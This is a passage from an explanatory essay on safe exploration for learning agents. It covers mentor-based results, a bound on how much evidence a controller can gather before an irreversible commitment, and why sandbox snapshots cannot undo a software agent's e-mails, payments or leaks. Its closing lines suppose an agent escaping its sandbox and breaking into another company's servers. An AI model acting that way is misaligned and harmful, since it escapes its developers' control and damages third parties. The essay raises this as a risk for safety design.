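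Plaut and colleagues also extend the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. A wrong action can reduce reward immediately and lead to worse states for the rest of the run. In their proof, they treat a harmful change in what happens next like a small chance of catastrophe, so the limit on catastrophe also limits the later losses. Under similar assumptions, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's without any resets, even if the agent never sees the same state twice.

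The agent only becomes as good as its mentor, though. Kosoy's agent can surpass its adviser, but it needs a finite list of worlds that includes the true one. Both agents need help before they act, from someone who already knows how to avoid the traps.

### Evidence before commitment

Without an adviser, an agent can sometimes still learn which world it is in by taking small, safe steps. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) works out when this is possible. A controller has to be safe under every model of the system that is plausible at the start. Saligrama defines commitment as the first action after which no safe continuation exists under at least one of those models. The controller therefore needs evidence against that model before it commits.

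The main example is a machine that may be healthy or worn. At each step the controller chooses a power level u between 0 and U and earns u. Running at power u uses up $\theta u^2$ of a fixed heat reserve $d_0$, which never recovers, if the machine is worn, and none if it is healthy. The controller sees only a noisy sensor reading, which averages θu for a worn machine and 0 for a healthy one.

Running the machine at low power seems like a sensible test. But each step yields evidence of

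$$\frac{\theta^2 u^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where σ is the size of the sensor noise. (The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, roughly how strongly the readings favour the true model on a logarithmic scale.) Evidence and heat both grow with $u^2$, so halving the power quarters both, and spreading the test over more steps gains nothing. By the time a worn machine would have exhausted its reserve, the controller has collected at most

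$$\frac{\theta d_0}{2\sigma^2}$$

however long it takes. To keep the probability of damage below 1/T², it needs about 2 ln T.

With θ = 1, σ = 1 and a reserve of 4, the available evidence is 2, but a run of a million steps requires nearly 28. If U is 1, a controller that knows the machine is healthy earns 1,000,000, and one that stays within the worn machine's reserve earns 2,000. By Saligrama's bound, every safe controller on a healthy machine loses at least about 7% of the difference between these earnings, or roughly 67,000. The loss grows in proportion to time, as in the two worlds, although here the agent can make unlimited careful observations.

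The result changes if a safe test can be repeated without using anything up. In Saligrama's braking example, full braking is both the safest action and the most informative one. The controller can brake until it has enough information, and its regret is then of order √(T log T), or about 3,700 over a million steps. A baseline policy can help in the same way, but only if following it provides information about better policies and returns the system to a state where the test can be repeated. A baseline that only runs the machine at low power would be safe but would never provide the evidence needed to justify another policy.

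An engineer could also change the problem by adding a better sensor. Halving σ quadruples the evidence without using any more of the reserve. An adviser who can recognise a worn machine by its sound provides evidence without using any of the reserve.

### Rolling back a software agent

A software agent, such as a language model that edits files and runs commands, seems to avoid these problems because a computer's state is easy to copy. Its developers can run it in a sandbox (an isolated virtual machine) and save a snapshot of the disk and memory. If the agent deletes the wrong files, loading the snapshot restores them.

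The snapshot contains only what is inside the sandbox. Suppose an agent corrects 500 customer records and e-mails the customers about the changes. Restoring the snapshot recovers the old records but does not recall the e-mails. If the list of sent e-mails was also inside the sandbox, the restored agent has no record of them and will probably send all 500 again. A log that survives the rollback prevents the duplicates.

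Repeated testing has the same problem because DSMC assumes that every run starts from the same state. After the first run, the customers have received an e-mail, and a payment service may have charged a card. Later runs then start from a different state, even if the sandbox is identical. For a valid test, developers need simulated customers and services that they can restore along with the agent, but simulated customers may not react as real ones would.

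An agent can undo some outside actions, for example by cancelling an order or reversing a payment. This resembles the reset policy in *Leave no Trace*, and the agent could act only when the chance of undoing the action is high enough. As with the puck, the check on whether an action can be undone has to cover everything that matters. A refund returns the money, but the customer still remembers the mistake, and no later action can make a leaked password secret again.

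When a message cannot be undone, the agent is committed once it is sent. The agent can first draft the message, check it against the records and ask a person, all inside the sandbox, while the system holds the message back. This takes time, and a person who has to approve hundreds of routine messages may stop reading them. Holding back only the messages that cannot be undone would leave fewer to approve, provided that the system classifies them correctly.

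None of this helps if the agent finds a way out of the sandbox. If it broke into another company's servers, for example, its developers could restore their own machines from a snapshot, but not the other company's.
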